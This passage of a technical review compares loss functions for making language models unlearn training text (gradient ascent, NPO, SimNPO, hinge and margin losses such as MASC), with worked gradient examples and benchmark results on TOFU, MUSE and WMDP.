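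Their full method, targeted preference optimisation (TPO), uses a saturating loss on the unwanted logits, so its results are not evidence for gradient ascent. But they also tested gradient ascent with ChatGPT's token selection. On TOFU, selection generally improved utility at a similar forget quality across the methods they tried. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, however, gradient ascent's forget quality was close to zero with or without selection, so choosing the right tokens doesn't ensure the right amount of suppression.

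### Mixing in safe answers

Retain data can be hard to collect and may have little in common with the forget set. Pang and colleagues therefore pair each forget example with K − 1 safe texts. On TOFU, these are the most similar examples from the retain set, or "I don't know" if nothing is similar enough. For news and Harry Potter text, GPT-4o-mini writes passages on similar subjects without the unwanted content.

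They call the method smoothed gradient ascent (SGA), after label smoothing, a technique that spreads a little of the training target over other labels. A smoothing rate r controls the mixture. Their equations don't all agree on its sign, but under their definition of the labels, a negative rate r = −s gives the loss

−(1 + s(K − 1)/K) L_f + (s/K) Σₖ Lₖ

where L_f is the ordinary loss on the unwanted text and the Lₖ are the losses on the safe texts. With K = 5 and s = 2, the unwanted text has a weight of 2.6 and the four safe texts have weights of 0.4 each, or 1.6 together. The difference is always exactly one, so a larger s brings the two sides closer in proportion while strengthening both. The loss remains unbounded.

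The results vary widely between models. On TOFU's smallest forget set, the best rate raised forget quality on OPT-2.7B from 0.05 to 0.40, with utility almost unchanged. On Llama-2-7B, no rate improved on plain gradient ascent, which scored 0.007. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe texts instead, forget quality rose to 0.27 on Llama-2-7B but fell below plain gradient ascent's score on Phi-1.5.

SGA also doesn't reliably prevent collapse. In the Harry Potter test, it cut Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 47 to 11, close to the original 9, but on OPT-2.7B the best perplexity was still around 670,000. On MUSE News, SGA raised the score for retained knowledge from 0 to 1.9. Pang and colleagues count this as a pass because it is above zero, but a model retrained without the forget set scores 55.

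### An automated search

Because there are so many possible restraints and weights, *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) used a language model to search for good combinations. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, wrote candidate losses as short Python functions and set the number of passes over the data for each. The functions could use only the average log-probabilities of the forget and retain texts under the current and original models. Batorski and Swoboda fine-tuned a model with each candidate, scored the model half on forgetting and half on utility, and had Qwen revise the best losses. A run tested 65 losses and took 10 to 20 hours on two A100 processors.

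The instructions to Qwen encouraged variety, and the first ten candidates included saturating and hinge losses. For MUSE Books, where the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from fan-written pages about them, the search nevertheless settled on

0.7 log p(y_f) − log p(y_r) + 0.3 max( log p₀(y_r) − log p(y_r), 0 )

The first term is plain gradient ascent with a reduced weight, and the second is an ordinary retain loss. The third is a hinge on the retained text rather than the unwanted text. It raises the weight on a retained text from 1 to 1.3 only if that text is less likely than under the original model.

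The table gives the results. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model for comparison. The ideal privacy leakage is zero.

| Method | Word-for-word recall of the novels | Knowledge of the novels | Privacy leakage | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.6 | 58.3 | −56.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | −24.1 | 0 |
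| Gradient difference | 0 | 0 | −24.6 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | −31.2 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0 | 0 | −19.8 | 48.3 |
| EvoMU | 0 | 7.3 | −27.3 | 53.6 |

EvoMU's loss preserved the most knowledge that the model was meant to retain, although it is similar in form to gradient difference, which preserved almost none. Its privacy leakage was closer to zero than NPO's, but further from zero than that of gradient ascent, gradient difference or SimNPO.

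The searches on other benchmarks mostly found losses from the same family. For WMDP's biology questions, the search chose 1.5 log p(y_f) − log p(y_r) plus terms from the original model. Those terms are constants because the original model is fixed, so they have no effect on training, although Batorski and Swoboda credit them with anchoring the model. The loss is therefore gradient difference with a different weight. It cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 73% to 25% and lowered MMLU from 65% to 53%. The baseline version of gradient difference suppressed the hazardous answers about as well but left MMLU at 26%, about the score from guessing. NPO left it at 51%. Of the five losses the search selected, only the one for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors has a forget term that fades.

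This is the best evidence that gradient ascent's poor reputation comes partly from badly tuned baselines. It is weaker than it looks because the search selected losses using the same kind of benchmark scores that Batorski and Swoboda then report, and most rival methods had no comparable search. They did run a grid search for SimNPO, and it still fell short, but they ran that search only on the TOFU task where EvoMU had selected a fading loss.

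They also ran a relearning test on WMDP, fine-tuning each model on 20% of the forget set. The NPO and SimNPO models regained the hazardous knowledge quickly, whereas the EvoMU model hardly changed for about 800 steps. All three eventually reached similar levels. On this task, at least, the continued pressure did leave more to undo, but it only delayed recovery.

### Knowing when to stop

The main objection is that all these restraints have settings, and the right settings differ from case to case. Two groups can use nominally the same method and get very different models. On MUSE News, gradient difference scored 5.9 for retained knowledge in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, but 28.2 in the comparison by Batorski and Swoboda. When Batorski and Swoboda took the loss that EvoMU found for forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors and reused it on MUSE Books, word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter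 novels remained at 40. That loss puts more weight on forgetting than the one found for MUSE Books (1.2 compared with 0.7), so the weight can't explain the weaker suppression. The training settings might, because the MUSE Books runs used twice the learning rate and half the batch size of the TOFU runs.

There may also be no single right moment to stop training. In Ramakrishna and colleagues' gradient difference run, retained knowledge fell sharply at first and then began to recover, which favours training longer. But after the seventh pass, the membership attack's success fell below chance, a sign of too much suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds that ascent on the forget set doesn't reverse the original training, so the model may never match the retrained reference.

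Defenders can reply that other methods need tuning too. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that all its baselines, including DPO, were highly sensitive to the learning rate and needed separate tuning for every model and forget set. A search can also find the stopping point along with the loss. Batorski and Swoboda let Qwen choose the number of training passes, and the chosen loss used seven. When they fixed the number at ten instead, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on retained TOFU questions fell from 0.90 to 0.66, with no meaningful gain in forgetting. The search takes a day of computation per request, which is much more than a single fine-tuning run but much less than retraining a large model.

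However, EvoMU's search uses a score that always counts less of the unwanted text as better. On the same TOFU task, the selected model's answers about the forgotten authors had no overlap with the true answers, whereas the retrained reference model's had an overlap of 0.39. Such a score suits a developer who wants to remove hazardous answers and keep everything else intact. For a privacy request, excessive suppression can itself reveal that a text was in the training data, so the score would have to compare the model's results on that text with its results on unseen text, as Jang and colleagues' stopping rule does.

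## The case for losses that weaken as the text becomes unlikely

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on text that the model has already stopped producing, so something outside the loss has to end the training. Supporters of saturating losses want the loss itself to limit training, by pushing strongly while the unwanted text is likely and fading once it isn't. The push on each token in the forget set then weakens as that token becomes unlikely, and running too long does little extra damage. Some supporters also want a stronger push than gradient ascent gives in the early steps, when the model still has the text memorised.

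### The unlikelihood loss

Unlikelihood training penalises the unwanted token u with −log(1 − p_u). Since 1 − p_u is the total probability of all the other tokens, this is the ordinary prediction loss for the outcome "anything but u". In terms of the logits,

−log(1 − p_u) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − log Σⱼ≠ᵤ exp(zⱼ)

The unwanted logit appears only in the first sum, and every other logit appears in both. Differentiating gives

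gradient on z_u = p_u

gradient on zⱼ = −pⱼ p_u / (1 − p_u) for every other token j

With gradient ascent, the gradient is 1 − p_u on the unwanted logit and −pⱼ on each other logit. The unlikelihood loss multiplies both by p_u / (1 − p_u), which is 9 when p_u is 0.90, 1 when it is 0.50 and about 0.001 when it is 0.001. In the three-token example, the gradient on the unwanted logit falls from 0.90 to 0.001 as the token is suppressed, whereas under gradient ascent it rises.

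The table compares the two losses on that example, with the same settings as before.

| Steps | Unwanted token, gradient ascent | Answer margin | Unwanted token, unlikelihood | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 2.71 | 0.900 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.806 | 1.89 | 0.199 | −1.10 |
| 8 | 0.394 | −0.09 | 0.088 | −2.11 |
| 13 | 0.0003 | −8.06 | 0.051 | −2.75 |
| 100 | practically 0 | about −180 | 0.006 | about −5 |

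With the unlikelihood loss, the unwanted token becomes less likely than the runner-up at the third step instead of the eighth. Its probability then keeps falling, but more slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps.

At a single position, the gradients of negative likelihood and unlikelihood point in the same direction, so the two losses change the model in nearly the same way but at different speeds. The freed probability goes to the same tokens, and the squeezing effect still applies. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed targeted negative training, criticise both losses for not specifying the new distribution. They combined each loss with ordinary training on acceptable tokens and tested the combination on two data sets. Negative likelihood made word repetitions 17 times as frequent as in the original model on one data set and 38 times as frequent on the other. Unlikelihood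 had a milder side effect, a stray "??" in 1.1% and 5.4% of the outputs.

### Why the loss works token by token

Suppose a model has memorised a 50-token passage and gives each token a probability of 0.9. If it always picks its most likely next token, it will reproduce the passage word for word, yet the probability of the whole passage is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If the unlikelihood loss used this probability in place of p_u, its factor would be about 0.005 instead of 9, and the push on each token's logit would be 0.0005 instead of 0.90, so training would hardly begin to suppress the passage.

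Welleck and colleagues call one version "sequence-level" because the unwanted tokens come from a continuation the model writes. The loss is still a sum of single-token penalties, −log(1 − p), one for each token in the continuation that belongs to a repeated phrase. After token-level training followed by 1,500 of these updates, crowdworkers preferred the model's continuations to the baseline's in 82% of comparisons.

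That success may not carry over to unlearning, because Welleck and colleagues' token-level objective also rewards the correct next word at the same position as the penalty. In unlearning, there is usually no correct word to reward.

### The slow start and the mean teacher

In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, Klochkov (2025) had trouble with gradient ascent because it pushes only weakly early in training. His method keeps a second copy of the model, the teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the trained model's. Each step lowers a small multiple of the forget loss plus a penalty on the difference between the two models' predictions for ordinary web text. The penalty keeps the model near its teacher, but the teacher's weights follow the model's, so both gradually move away from the starting point. Klochkov proves that, when the multiple is small enough,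 the path approximates natural gradient descent, which favours weight changes that barely affect predictions on the web text.

On MUSE News, the mean teacher hardly moved the model when the forget loss was log-likelihood or NPO, until two passes of training with AdamW had shifted the model away from its starting point. With the unlikelihood loss it did not need this initial training, and Klochkov chose this combination for his main experiments. The mean teacher stalls because it uses ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which moves slowly when gradients are small. AdamW rescales small gradients, so training still moves at a reasonable pace.

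The combination cut word-for-word recall of the news articles from 56 to 15, below the retrained reference's 22, and lowered retained knowledge only from 55.2 to 52.7. But the model could still answer most questions about the articles. A variant that removed more of this knowledge also cut the MMLU score from 40 to 31. In another test, fine-tuning on unrelated chat data largely restored both the knowledge and the score. In one sample, the model continued an article with a few plausible sentences and then wrote "nobody will be" over and over.

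Klochkov's baselines are evidence against the view that the loss is what matters. With good ordinary text and an early stop, gradient ascent did no worse than NPO and unlikelihood, the two losses designed to weaken as the text becomes unlikely. He trained all three with AdamW and a KL penalty on web text, and stopped once word-for-word recall had fallen to the reference's level. Retained knowledge was then 50.7 with gradient ascent, 50.1 with NPO and 49.9 with unlikelihood. All three had privacy leakage of around 90, a sign of heavy over-suppression, compared with −39 for the mean teacher.

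### Negative preference optimization

NPO works on whole texts, and avoids the problem of tiny probabilities by comparing a text's probability with its starting value. Zhang and colleagues derived it from the preference loss DPO by treating the unwanted text as a losing answer and leaving out the winning one. With a factor of two in front, this gives

−(2/β) log σ( −β log [p(y)/p₀(y)] ) = (2/β) log( 1 + [p(y)/p₀(y)]^β )

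where y is the unwanted text and p₀ is the model before unlearning. The two sides are equal because −log σ(−t) = log(1 + eᵗ). Differentiating with respect to the model's weights gives the gradient of log p(y), as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so W is one however long the text is. As p falls below p₀, W falls towards zero.

If training lowers the probability of every token in the 50-token passage from 0.9 to 0.5, the passage's log-likelihood falls by 29.4, from −5.3 to −34.7. With β = 0.1, the ratio (p/p₀)^β is e^−2.94, or 0.053, so W is 0.10 and the push is a tenth of what gradient ascent would apply. With β = 0.01, W is still 0.85, and with β = 1 it is below 10⁻¹².

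As β approaches zero, (p/p₀)^β approaches one for any fixed p, so W approaches one and NPO turns into gradient ascent. The loss minus the constant (2/β) log 2 approaches log p(y) − log p₀(y).

NPO therefore doesn't fade at a fixed probability. For a one-token answer whose probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.001, W is still 0.67 with β = 0.1, whereas the unlikelihood gradient is 0.001. In a long text the log-likelihoods add up, so W can fall most of the way to zero while the average token is still fairly likely. A few very improbable tokens can also lower the weight for the whole text, including tokens that are still likely. W never exceeds one while p is below p₀, so NPO doesn't speed up gradient ascent's slow start. Yin and colleagues, who argue that fading losses leave the text recoverable, describe NPO's push on a token as shrinking in proportion to p^β.

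### How fast the two losses drift

Zhang and colleagues back NPO with a theorem about logistic regression. They consider n forget examples, each an input vector with a label of zero or one, and run gradient descent on all of them with step size η and no retain loss. The theorem assumes that

- there are no more examples than input dimensions, and the input vectors are linearly independent;
- the starting weights have bounded length, and the inputs are neither very long nor very short;
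- different inputs are nearly at right angles, with dot products no larger than a constant divided by n;
- for NPO, the step size is at most one.

Let D be the overall change in the forget examples' logits after t steps, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Then, up to constants that don't depend on t or n,

gradient ascent: D grows like η t / √n

NPO: D grows like √n log(1 + η t / n)

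In training on a single example, gradient ascent moves the label's logit by about the same amount at every step once the label is improbable. NPO multiplies that amount by W, which is by then roughly proportional to p^β, so each further unit drop in the label's log-likelihood takes about e^β times as many steps as the one before. If the input has length one, the step size is one and the label is already improbable at the start, gradient ascent lowers the log-likelihood by about 100 in 100 steps and by about 1,000 in 1,000. With β = 0.1, NPO lowers it by about 29 in 100 steps and about 53 in 1,000.

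NPO still drifts, even though its loss is bounded below by zero. The loss approaches zero only as the probability does, so a long enough run will suppress the text to any degree. The theorem also covers drift only on the forget examples, so it doesn't show how much either loss damages other predictions. Because of the near-right angles, training on one example barely affects the others, which may be a poor model of forget sets like TOFU's, where hundreds of answers share a style and a subject.

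In Zhang and colleagues' two-cloud simulation, NPO with a retain loss moved slowly away from the reference in its predictions on the retained data, then stabilised. This happened even at ten times the learning rate they used for gradient ascent.

### The first results on TOFU

In the 2024 experiments that made NPO popular, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes over the TOFU forget sets and repeated each run with five random seeds. They compared each method at the pass where its forget quality peaked, which favours methods that collapse because it scores them as if training had stopped at the best time. They counted a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful, which is a lenient threshold for a p-value of this kind.

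When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only the NPO variants passed this threshold. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed it and kept most of the model's utility. Gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss, peaked below 0.05 in both cases and then collapsed, while NPO's forget quality rose for several passes and then held steady. The model trained with NPO and a retain loss answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but with the wrong facts.

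The retain loss protected utility, and in the 10% task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 also improved forget quality, which fell again when the weight reached 5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, which is roughly how the retrained reference behaves.

On larger forget sets, NPO with a retain loss passed the threshold when forgetting 20% and 30% of the authors, but at 50% its forget quality was only about 0.001. Raising the retain weight to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05 at 50%, and a weight of 12 did the same at 90%, with utility above 0.55 in both cases. A fading loss evidently needs tuning too, although in these experiments it was less sensitive than gradient ascent to when training stopped.

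### Removing the reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, attribute NPO's remaining problems to its comparison with the original model. NPO's loss depends on how far a text's probability has moved from its starting value, regardless of what that value was. It may therefore suppress barely remembered texts more than necessary and strongly memorised texts too little. When they used NPO to make a model forget 5% of the TOFU authors, forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers, 0.58 on the shorter half, and close to zero on the most strongly memorised answers.

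They also point out that W stays near one for most texts during the first pass, so NPO starts out much like gradient ascent and does most of its damage to utility early. This seems to conflict with part of their explanation for the memorised texts, that a high starting probability makes W smaller. W is one for every text at the first step, so any difference in W between texts can only develop later.

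Deleting p₀ from the weight doesn't help, because W then equals two for every text, which is gradient ascent with a larger step. Their alternative, SimNPO, takes the average log-likelihood per token instead:

−(2/β) log σ( −(β/|y|) log p(y) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and γ is an optional margin that they normally set to zero. Let g be the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is p(y) to the power 1/|y|. The weight on the gradient of log p(y) is then

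(1/|y|) · 2g^β / (1 + g^β)

For the 50-token passage with β = 1, the second factor is 0.95 when every token has probability 0.9, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.002 at 0.001. A five-token answer with the same average gets the same factor, so the fading no longer depends on length. The calculation doesn't use the original model, so there is no need to run a second model during training.

Fan and colleagues tested the length effect on small GPT-2 models trained on artificial sequences over ten states. One part of the forget set had sequences of 20 steps and the other had sequences of 5. When both methods forgot the short sequences as well as a retrained model does, NPO lost more accuracy on the retained data than SimNPO did.

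On TOFU, when the model had to forget 5% of the authors, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO reached 0.79. Their utility was almost equal (0.58 and 0.57, compared with 0.62 before unlearning). Gradient difference kept a utility of 0.56, but its forget quality was around 10⁻⁹. On MUSE News, SimNPO scored 39.7 for retained knowledge and NPO scored 37.6, both well short of the retrained reference's 53.8.

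Some of SimNPO's advantage may come from normalizing by length rather than from fading. As β approaches zero, its weight becomes 1/|y|, and the method becomes gradient ascent averaged over the length of each text. Fan and colleagues found that this version, combined with a retain loss, also did better than ordinary gradient difference.

### What newer comparisons show

Later comparisons favor SimNPO over NPO. *OpenUnlearning* gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU and scored them on forgetting, privacy and utility, using the harmonic mean of the three as the overall score.

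| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO ranked first of the eight methods, just ahead of RMU, which alters the model's internal representations and scored 0.52. NPO preserved utility almost perfectly, but it did badly on privacy because it suppressed the forgotten answers well beyond the level of the retrained reference. Its loss weakens as the text becomes unlikely, but evidently too late to prevent this. Gradient difference suppressed the answers much further still.

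The tuning may have made this worse, because settings were selected only on forgetting and utility. The privacy tests were left out because they need a retrained reference. With other selection criteria, NPO might have stopped closer to that reference. *OpenUnlearning* also warns that different ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

Whether NPO does better than improved forms of gradient ascent also depends on the measure. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* found that NPO scored notably higher on forget quality than the paper's own weighted methods, but those methods preserved more of what the model should retain. The ranking of the two approaches was different under extraction strength, which measures how little of a text's opening a model needs to reproduce the rest.

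Results on SimNPO's utility also conflict. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that utility fell sharply below the original model's, even with a retain loss, and attributed this to the missing reference model, since nothing in the loss limits how far the model moves from its starting point. That explanation is incomplete, because NPO doesn't hold the model near its starting point either and uses p₀ only to set when its push fades. The same SimNPO loss kept utility at 1.00 in *OpenUnlearning*, so the difference probably comes from the tuning, the retain data or how the two teams measured utility.

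## The case for margin and hinge losses

A saturating loss suppresses a text more and more slowly but never stops, so a long enough run can still suppress it to any degree. Supporters of hinge losses think training should stop once the model no longer prefers the unwanted text. A model that always picks its most likely next token stops writing an unwanted token as soon as another token outranks it, whether the unwanted token's probability is 0.4 or 0.0004. A hinge loss therefore pushes the token down only until it trails the most likely alternative by a set margin, so the developer chooses the amount of suppression instead of leaving it to the number of training steps.

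### From classifiers to language models

The hinge loss is best known from the support vector machine, a method for separating two classes of points. The classifier gives each point a score f, and the loss is max(0, 1 − y f), where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A point on the correct side of the boundary with |f| ≥ 1 has zero loss, so only points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect the result. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* credits the loss to Cortes and Vapnik (1995).

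Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, applied the idea to whole texts. A summarisation model wrote several candidate summaries of each document, and they ranked these by similarity to a reference summary. They then trained the model on pairs of candidates with

max( 0, β − log p(y₊) + log p(y₋) )

where y₊ is the better candidate and β is the margin. On four data sets, this loss raised the average overlap with the reference summaries by 4.3%. Three alternatives, including a margin that grew with the difference in quality, raised it by 3.5 to 3.6%. The model also still improved by 3.5% without any term to keep it near its starting point, compared with about 4.1% with one. Gradient ascent usually fails badly without such a term. The comparison flatters the hinge, though, because the model can meet the margin by making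 the better summary more likely.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used pairs drawn from people's preferences between summaries, with a margin of one, and added ordinary training on reference summaries. When other models had written the paired summaries, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's own summaries kept getting longer. Training converged when the pairs came from the model itself. A loss that can reach zero evidently doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. But it does stop training on pairs that already meet the margin, since *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives that these have exactly zero influence.

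Unlearning usually offers no better answer to pair with the unwanted one, so the competitor has to come from the model's own ranking. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, took this approach to deleting single facts from GPT-J, an open model. They assumed an attacker who has twenty guesses and can look inside the model. Applying the output layer to the activations of an earlier layer gives a provisional ranking of the vocabulary, and a "deleted" answer often still ranks high there. Their loss therefore averages the following hinge over several layers:

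max( 0, p_answer − p_k + m )

Here p_k is the probability of the k-th most likely token in that layer and m is the margin.

With ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix, the attack recovered 22% of the answers on CounterFact, a set of simple facts, when the edit only minimised the answer's probability, and 4% when it used the hinge loss. On a second data set, zsRE, the hinge loss cut recovery only from 41% to 31%. Making the predictions in each layer as uncertain as possible cut recovery to 2% on CounterFact and 3% on zsRE.

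The hinge, which enforces only the comparison written into it, also gave little protection against other attacks. An attack based on finding tokens whose probability changes sharply between layers recovered 20% of the CounterFact answers, compared with 25% after plain minimisation. Rephrasing the question recovered 28%, compared with 23%. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) later included the same loss among its defences for models that answer questions about images.

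### A hinge on log-probabilities

Let u be the unwanted token, c its most likely competitor and g the required margin. The loss is

max( 0, g + log p_u − log p_c )

The softmax normaliser cancels, so the loss equals max(0, g + z_u − z_c). While it is positive, its gradients are

gradient on z_u = 1

gradient on z_c = −1

gradient on every other logit = 0

Once the margin is met, all of them are zero. If another alternative overtakes c during training, it becomes the new competitor.

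The table shows this loss applied to the three-token example with g = 1 and a step size of 0.5. Each step lowers the unwanted token's logit by 0.5 and raises the runner-up's by 0.5, so the answer margin falls by 1.

| Steps | Unwanted | Runner-up | Other | Answer margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 2.71 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 0.797 | 0.144 | 0.058 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.305 | 0.075 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
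| 3 | 0.394 | 0.528 | 0.078 | −0.29 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.201 | 0.733 | 0.066 | −1.29 | 0 |

With the hinge loss, updates stop after four steps. At the step size of one used in the earlier tables, the hinge reaches the same place in two steps. Unlikelihood takes four steps to pass a margin of one, and gradient ascent takes nine. Under the hinge, the third token's logit never moves and its probability ends higher than it started, whereas that probability had fallen by about half after 13 steps of gradient ascent.

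At the end of the run, greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, avoids the unwanted one. Sampling still produces it one time in five. In general, the margin sets a ceiling on this rate. If p_u is at most p_c e⁻ᵍ and the two probabilities add up to no more than one, then

p_u ≤ 1 / (1 + eᵍ)

A margin of one allows the unwanted text up to 27% of the time, a margin of 4.6 up to 1%, and a margin of 6.9 up to 0.1%. The right margin depends on the text. One time in five may be reasonable for a common genre such as "historical", but not for instructions to make a weapon.

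The cut-off also helps when the same prompt and answer appear in both the forget and retain sets. Gradient difference can't hold the answer at a moderate probability in that case, but a hinge of weight one combined with a retain loss of weight one or less can. The hinge outweighs the retain loss until the model reaches the margin, and after that the retain loss keeps the model from going further. With g = 1, the probability of the unwanted answer settles near 0.27.

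However, a single margin works badly for some tokens. In "Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction", the hinge pushes down even "fiction" at full strength until a worse word scores higher. A developer can select which tokens to suppress, as Zhou and colleagues did, or vary the margin by taking each token's target from a reference model, as Yin and colleagues did.

### The margin as a stopping rule

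Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, use the margin to end training as well as to define the loss. Their method, MASC, compares the unwanted token with its k most likely alternatives together:

M = β z_u − log Σ exp(β zᵥ), summed over the top k alternatives v

With β = 1, the function σ(M) is the probability that the model would choose the unwanted token if it could pick only from that token and those k alternatives. Training aims to bring this restricted probability down to a threshold ρ, which is the same as bringing M down to τ = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The loss on each token is

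max( 0, M − τ + η ) / η

where η is a small buffer. While the loss is active, it lowers the unwanted logit with a push of β/η and divides an equal upward push among the k alternatives, with the likeliest getting the most. All other logits have a gradient of zero. MASC also applies a KL penalty on retained text.

MASC periodically checks a random sample of 8 to 16 forget texts during training and stops training when the share of tokens above the threshold has fallen to a tolerance α. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that if at least a fraction 1 − α of a text's T tokens are at or below the threshold, then with β = 1 the probability of reproducing the text exactly is at most ρ^⌈(1 − α)T⌉. With their TOFU settings of ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.475, the bound for a 50-token answer is 0.7²⁷, or about 0.00007.

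The guarantee is much weaker for a fact that depends on one word. The bound for a single token is 0.7, and it doesn't hold for the 47.5% of tokens that may stay above the threshold. The stopping rule also averages over the sample, so an individual text can exceed the tolerance. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't cover paraphrases either.

The method took 88 seconds on one H100 processor to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, while six other methods took 305 to 983 seconds. Some of the saving came from training only small add-on matrices, but full fine-tuning still took 141 seconds. Model utility was 0.67, slightly above its value before unlearning. Forget quality was about 3 × 10⁻⁷, far better than the other methods' scores in this comparison, but the model still clearly failed to match the retrained reference.

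The table gives results on MUSE. For each data set, scores in the first column should be close to the reference's, and scores in the second should be high.

| Method | News: knowledge to forget | News: retained knowledge | News: seconds | Books: knowledge to forget | Books: retained knowledge | Books: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 32.6 | 55.3 | – | 30.3 | 68.7 | – |
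| Gradient difference | 25.3 | 34.4 | 2,518 | 0 | 41.2 | 572 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 51.8 | 44.4 | 4,063 | 23.3 | 67.7 | 2,570 |
| SimNPO | 45.8 | 37.0 | 1,878 | 0 | 47.8 | 2,648 |
| MASC | 19.4 | 23.1 | 139 | 30.9 | 65.3 | 65 |

MASC came close to the reference on both measures in about a minute on the books, but on the news articles it removed too much and lost more than half of the knowledge it was meant to retain. The cut-off applies only to the forget loss at each token, so it doesn't limit how far the shared weights move before every token has met the margin.

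Another test rounded the model weights to four bits each, a common way to save memory that can undo small weight changes. Word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter books rose from 0 to 71 for SimNPO and from 0 to 49 for NPO with a KL penalty, but stayed at about 1 for MASC and 0 for gradient difference. These results fit the claim that a fading loss changes the weights too little, although the methods also differed in their training settings.

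MASC still needs tuning. Di Gennaro and colleagues used tolerances of 0.475 for TOFU, 0.55 for the news articles and 0.10 for the books, and they also varied the threshold and the number of alternatives, k. Adding alternatives raises their combined score even if the model hasn't changed, which makes the margin easier to meet. When they raised k from 10 to 1,000 on TOFU, training stopped at step 74 instead of 82, and the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones rose from 0.30 to 0.64.

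### The inverted hinge loss

The margin loss in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* uses probabilities instead of their logarithms:

1 + p_u − p_c

Despite its name, the inverted hinge loss has no cut-off, and it is bounded only because probabilities are bounded. Adding a maximum with zero would change nothing, because p_c can't exceed one, so the loss is never negative. It is in effect a hinge that requires the competitor to lead by a probability of one, which no finite logits can achieve.

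Its gradients combine the earlier softmax derivative, p(1 − p) for a token's own logit, with the derivative for another token's logit, which is −p times that other token's probability. Applying both to p_u − p_c gives

gradient on z_u = p_u (1 − p_u + p_c)

gradient on z_c = −p_c (1 − p_c + p_u)

gradient on zᵥ = pᵥ (p_c − p_u) for every other token v

The paper's main text prints the last of these as pᵥ(p_c − p_u − 1), but the extra −1 appears to be a misprint, and the appendix derives the correct formula. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the gradients must sum to zero, and with the extra −1 they don't. At the start of the three-token example, the correct gradients are 0.144, −0.110 and −0.034, which sum to zero. The printed formula would make the last one −0.074.

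The table shows the example with a step size of one.

| Steps | Unwanted | Runner-up | Other | Gradient on unwanted logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.714 | 0.203 | 0.083 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.395 | 0.498 | 0.107 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.131 | 0.798 | 0.072 | 0.22 |
| 13 | 0.034 | 0.936 | 0.030 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The loss pushes the unwanted token down weakly at first, as gradient ascent does, and the push fades at the end, as it does with unlikelihood. The push is at most twice the unwanted token's probability. Training raises the third token's logit while the unwanted token is still ahead of the runner-up, then lowers it once the runner-up becomes more probable.

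The loss keeps raising the runner-up's probability long after it has overtaken the unwanted token's. In the example of Montenegro's genre, the model ends up assigning a 99.5% probability to romance. The retrained reference would have no basis for such confidence, and a log-probability hinge with a margin of one would have stopped raising the runner-up's probability at 0.73. Ren and colleagues class the loss as suppression rather than removal, but they still consider it more controlled and less damaging than gradient ascent, because it promotes the closest alternative, whereas gradient ascent often makes the output incoherent.

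### Differences and ratios

A margin can limit the difference between two tokens' probabilities or, if it uses log-probabilities, their ratio. The choice affects how strongly the loss pushes down the unwanted token's logit. If a memorised token has a probability of 0.99 and its competitor has 0.006, the inverted hinge loss, which uses probabilities, gives the unwanted logit a gradient of only 0.016, compared with 1 for the log-probability hinge. The softmax is nearly flat there, so even a large change in the logits barely changes the probabilities. Di Gennaro and colleagues give this as their reason for working with logits. AdamW's rescaling partly compensates, but a half-forgotten token still gets a much larger gradient than a memorised one in the same batch.

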